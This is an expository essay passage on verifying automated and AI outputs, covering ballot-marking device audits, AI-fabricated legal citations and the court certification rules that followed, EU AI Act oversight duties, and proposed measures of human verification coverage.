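A risk-limiting audit checks the vote count against the paper ballots, so it works only if the ballots show what voters chose. Stark (2024) argues that without a trustworthy record of the vote, no procedure can limit the risk of certifying a wrong outcome, and that audits may become "security theater". His example is Georgia's 2020 presidential election. All in-person voters in Georgia make their choices on the screen of a ballot-marking device, a computer that then prints their ballot. They are supposed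 to read the printout before scanning it.

In 2020 Matthew Bernhard and colleagues tested whether voters would notice errors on their printed ballots. They set up a realistic mock polling place for 241 participants and programmed the machines to change one choice on each printout. Among participants who were not prompted to check, 40% looked over the printout and only 6.6% told a poll worker that something was wrong. Spoken reminders to check the ballot helped, but a sign did little. People may be more careful when a real office is at stake, but the experiment gives no reason to expect that most would notice.

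Suppose a hacked device altered 1,000 ballots in a real election and 6.6% of the affected voters complained. Those 66 people could vote again, but 934 altered ballots would go into the box. Officials might not suspect the device, since a voter who pressed the wrong name would make the same complaint. A later audit would find that the scanners' count matched the altered paper ballots. That check would be correct, like Lean's check of the repaired polynomial proof, but the claim about what voters wanted would still be wrong.

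### Citations that lawyers don't look up

Someone with a legal database can check in minutes whether a cited case exists. In a claim for emergency housing in London, a barrister cited El Gendi v Camden, which doesn't exist. Its citation number belonged to a dispute about a charity's business rates.

Damien Charlotin, a French researcher, keeps the best-known list of such incidents. It contained 2,334 cases worldwide as of 23 November 2026, according to *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026). New cases fell from 462 in the first quarter of the year to 435 in the second and 376 in the third. Charlotin largely credits better AI tools. He also credits greater awareness of the problem, according to *10th Circuit addresses AI hallucinations with new human fact-check rule* (Henderson, 2026). Some of the latest fall may disappear as people send him decisions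 he missed.

Charlotin told Robert that he doesn't think there are that many cases, all things considered. But his list, *AI Hallucination Cases*, can't show how common fake citations are. It mostly covers decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on invented material, and no such decision exists if nobody looks the citation up. Eugene Volokh, a law professor, suspects that thousands of fakes have escaped notice.

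The Los Angeles Times article *How a custody fight over an old dog* (2026) describes a California dispute over a Labrador called Kyra in which a lawyer cited two invented cases. The opposing firm didn't notice and cited them too, including in a draft order that a judge then signed. Lawyers on both sides and the judge had the means to expose the fakes, but each could have assumed that somebody else had checked them.

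Checking whether a cited case exists catches only some of the errors. Legal Reader's *AI “Hallucinations” Are Now Showing Up in Court Filings* (2026) reports that the company LawDistrict analyzed 3,609 errors. In 53% of them the case was invented, but 26% misdescribed a real case and 20% were false quotations. To find those, a person has to read the decision.

### What lawyers have to do

In Formal Opinion 512, issued in July 2024, the American Bar Association advised lawyers never to rely on AI output without "an appropriate degree of independent verification or review", according to LawNext's *In First Ethics Ruling on Gen AI* (2024). How much is appropriate depends on the tool and the task, so a lawyer may have reason to check a well-tested tool less.

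England's High Court considered the fake El Gendi citation in *Ayinde v The London Borough of Haringey* (2025). It said that lawyers who use AI for research have a professional duty to check the results against authoritative sources, such as the National Archives' database of judgments, before they advise a client or address a court. Lawyers who rely on somebody else's AI research have the same duty, just as they are responsible for a trainee's work. The court added that a public reprimand would rarely be a sufficient response to fake material.

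In November 2026 the European Court of Human Rights barred a Romanian lawyer from representing people before it for two years, after she used AI to draft submissions with invented cases. The ease of checking them counted against her. UA.News' *The ECHR has barred a Romanian lawyer from representing applicants* quotes the court's remark that even a cursory search of its own database would have exposed many of the errors.

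Some lawyers left the checking to an AI system. In a New York trademark lawsuit, 14 of the 60 cases cited in one brief didn't exist. Greenberg Traurig's *From Hallucination To Sanctions* (2026) recounts that the lawyer put the brief through three rounds of AI review and never checked the citations himself. He filed more false citations after the court challenged him. In February 2026 the judge entered a default judgment, so his client lost the case, and in October she ordered him to pay $38,877.59 in fees and costs. In Louisiana, a law clerk found fabricated quotations in a draft. According to The Straits Times' *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026), the lawyer asked Claude to correct them and filed the result without reading it. The judge found seven more false or misrepresented quotations and fined him $1,000.

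Courts don't always penalize lawyers who breach this duty. In October 2026 a federal judge in Brooklyn held that lawyers must read the authorities they rely on, and found that a lawyer who had cited an invented case had broken the rules. Greenberg Traurig's *When Using AI Isn’t An Excuse* (2026) notes that the judge imposed no sanction, because a lower judge had already warned the lawyer and sanctions should go no further than deterrence requires.

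Judges make the same mistakes. Dechert's *AI Hallucinations Take Center Stage* (2026) describes a Mississippi judge's order that cited a nonexistent decision and quoted invented passages of the law he was ruling on. A clerk had used an AI tool. On 22 October 2026 the appeals court set aside the injunction that followed the order and reassigned the case to another judge.

### Rules that require a check

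Some American courts now want filers to confirm that they have checked. From 1 January 2027, anyone who signs a filing in the Tenth Circuit, a federal appeals court based in Denver, will certify that a human has independently verified it. Baker Botts' *Every Cite, Every Time* (2026) lists what the signature covers:

- the cited authorities exist
- the quotations and citations are accurate
- each authority supports the point it is cited for
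- the document complies with the court's rules and with ethical obligations

If the certificate is false, the court may strike out the document, treat the argument as abandoned or dismiss the appeal. The court first proposed the rule only for documents written with AI, but the final version applies to all documents. The broader rule is sensible because a false citation does the same harm whether a person or an AI invented it, and nobody has to argue about whether a spelling checker counts as AI.

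Other courts require less. Texas has given preliminary approval to a rule under which signers certify that citations, quotations and holdings aren't fabricated, but not that they support the argument. Florida's new rule requires filers to verify that authorities "exist and are accurately cited" (quoted in UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations*, 2026). In Pennsylvania, an advisory committee has proposed that filers certify that any AI-generated content, including summaries of the law, has been thoroughly reviewed.

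In 2024 the Fifth Circuit, which covers Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, rejected a proposed certificate because lawyers already had the necessary duties. The National Law Review's *The Tenth Circuit Should Adopt Its AI Verification Rule, With Clearer Standards* (2026) notes that the notice announcing this decision mistakenly cited a rule about bankruptcy appeals instead of one about attorney discipline. Nothing suggests that AI caused the error, which anyone who opened the cited rule would have noticed.

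### Logs and overseers in the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act, adopted in 2024, applies most of its requirements to high-risk systems, such as those that help decide who gets a job, a loan or a place at university. Its rules on logs resemble software independence. A high-risk system must be able to record events automatically. The companies that supply or use it must keep the logs they control, generally for at least six months, but the logging duty alone doesn't require anyone to read them.

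Other duties do require people to act. The table compares them.

| Duty | Who has it | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Logging | Suppliers and users | Automatic records, which they must keep |
| Design for oversight | Suppliers | A system that people can understand well enough to supervise, overrule and stop |
| Human oversight | Organisations that use the system | Supervisors with the necessary competence, training and authority |
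| Monitoring in use | Organisations that use the system | Watching how it works and reporting serious problems |
| Monitoring after sale | Suppliers | Actively collecting and analysing data on its performance |

Even these duties don't require someone to check every output. A supervisor could have the power to overrule a system that ranks job applicants, watch it all year and never compare one ranking with the applications. The Act is stricter about systems that identify people at a distance, for example from camera images. Nobody may generally act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it, though the law allows exceptions in policing and border control.

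An amendment that entered into force in July 2026 postponed the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 for systems in the Act's list of sensitive uses, including employment and credit, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already regulates. The logging and oversight duties still start together for any given system. The company in the billing example would probably have neither duty, because ordinary invoicing isn't on the list.

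### Verification Coverage

Konrad, Adam and colleagues (2026), in *The Open-Box Fallacy*, propose that developers and regulators report how well people can verify and control each use of an AI system, alongside its scores for ability. They reject the idea that regulators must first understand how a model works inside. Patients trust surgeons without a theory of the surgeon's brain, because there are exams, supervision, lawsuits and ways to withdraw a licence. Konrad and colleagues want similar arrangements for AI, and call their measure Verification Coverage. (It is unrelated to coverage in the argument from silence.)

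The measure has six components, each scored 1 if it is in place and well documented, and 0 if not. The last column applies them to the invoice function.

| Component | What it asks | Invoice function |
|---|---|---|
| Domain coverage | Does real use stay within the approved purpose? | 1: it only calculates interest |
| Verifier strength | Is there a sound way to check the outputs? | 1, if the tests are good enough |
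| Monitoring maturity | Would anyone detect failures after release? | 0: nobody compares bills with contracts |
| Accountability clarity | Is a named party responsible? | 1: the head of billing |
| Contestability | Can affected people get reasons and appeal? | 1: customers can dispute a bill |
| Revocation readiness | Do set conditions trigger withdrawal? | 0: there are none |

The function scores 4 out of 6, but Konrad and colleagues don't want regulators to rely on an average. Under their main rule, the lowest score on any required component decides the outcome, so a missing surveillance plan would block approval however good the other scores are. They cite a review of 692 AI medical devices approved in the United States, in which the documents for only 62, or 9%, contained a study for following the device's performance after release.

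A company could still score 6 without checking much, because the head of billing could supply both missing components on paper by writing a monitoring plan and a rule for withdrawing the function. For verifier strength, Konrad and colleagues suggest recording whether a check is present for each output, which could mean either that a test exists or that someone ran it. The measure would be more informative if it also included the share of outputs checked, the number of planted errors those checks caught, and what happened to the findings. These correspond to c, d and r in the model of expected loss.

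### Verified claims and accountability

*Don't Trust the Process* (Paris, Moon and Guo, 2026) makes a deeper criticism of technical methods for verifying what AI companies say. Companies often refuse outsiders full access to their models, citing trade secrets, privacy or security, so researchers have developed cryptographic and statistical methods that can confirm a specific claim without it. Paris and colleagues argue that these methods turn complicated governance problems into computations by making assumptions that don't hold, and that dishonest companies can exploit the gaps. The public may then trust a company because of a process that never addressed the real concern.

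A company that sells software for screening job applicants could prove cryptographically that the model it is running passed a fairness test. The proof wouldn't establish that the test resembled real applications, or give a rejected applicant anyone to complain to. If officials accepted the proof in place of an appeal, the company would become less accountable. A similar problem already exists without cryptography in New York City, which requires a bias audit of automated hiring tools. Konrad and colleagues note that an audit of group differences doesn't necessarily give a rejected individual a way to challenge the decision.

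This is a good objection to substituting technical checks for responsibility, but the checks are still useful. An applicant with a right of appeal is better off if she can also establish which model evaluated her application. Paris and colleagues themselves want to improve verification by combining technical and non-technical methods.

### The case against mandatory checks

A duty to check can be expensive. Suppose a lawyer cites 60 cases and spends two minutes confirming that each one exists and another twenty reading the relevant part. At $300 an hour, the two hours of confirming cost $600 and the twenty hours of reading cost $6,000, which a client may have to pay. Not all of this cost is new, since lawyers were already supposed to read their authorities, but it is not clear that a certificate makes more of them do so. The National Law Review supports the Tenth Circuit's rule but calls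 its effect unproven.

People can also satisfy the rule without checking. Signing a certificate takes a second, and the lawyer who relied on three rounds of AI review could have signed one too. In Mississippi, a federal judge fined four lawyers a total of $8,000 over briefs with invented cases and barred two of them from her district for two years. Zeta's *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* quotes her warning to local lawyers who act as a "rubberstamp" for colleagues from elsewhere. The silent approvals that multiplied at the software company carry a similar risk.

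At present, courts depend largely on opponents and judges who happen to notice fake citations. Courts could make token checks riskier for lawyers by testing a few citations themselves. If a clerk had looked up ten randomly chosen citations from the brief with 14 fakes among 60, the chance of finding at least one fake would have been about 95%. With only one fake in the brief, the chance would have been 17%. If lawyers knew the rate of spot checks, they would have a reason to take care, as in the inspection game. The checks would take a clerk perhaps twenty minutes per brief.

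Mandatory checks can also put the blame on people who can't easily do them. LawDistrict found that 60% of the American cases involved people representing themselves. They can learn to search a free database for a case name, but the Tenth Circuit's rule will also require them to certify that the decision supports their argument, and judging that is a large part of what lawyers train for. The court could reasonably punish someone who invents a case and then lies about it, and give someone who misread a real one a chance to correct the mistake. Clients are also at risk. The company that lost its trademark case by default had hired a lawyer so that it wouldn't have to check the law itself.

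The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls a person in this position a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. The person takes the blame for a system she had little control over. Suppose a welfare office requires a caseworker to approve 200 AI-written decisions in an eight-hour day, which gives her 2.4 minutes for each. If a proper check takes ten minutes, she can check only 48, but her name goes on all 200. When one of the other 152 is wrong, the office can say that a human reviewed it.

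The EU requires supervisors to have competence, training and authority, but these would help her only if the office also gave her enough time. The office could cut the number of decisions, or let her check 48 chosen at random and say openly that nobody had checked the rest. The High Court recognised that the people in charge share the responsibility. It told heads of chambers and managing partners to take practical measures to ensure their lawyers meet these duties, and warned that in future cases it would ask whether they had taken them.
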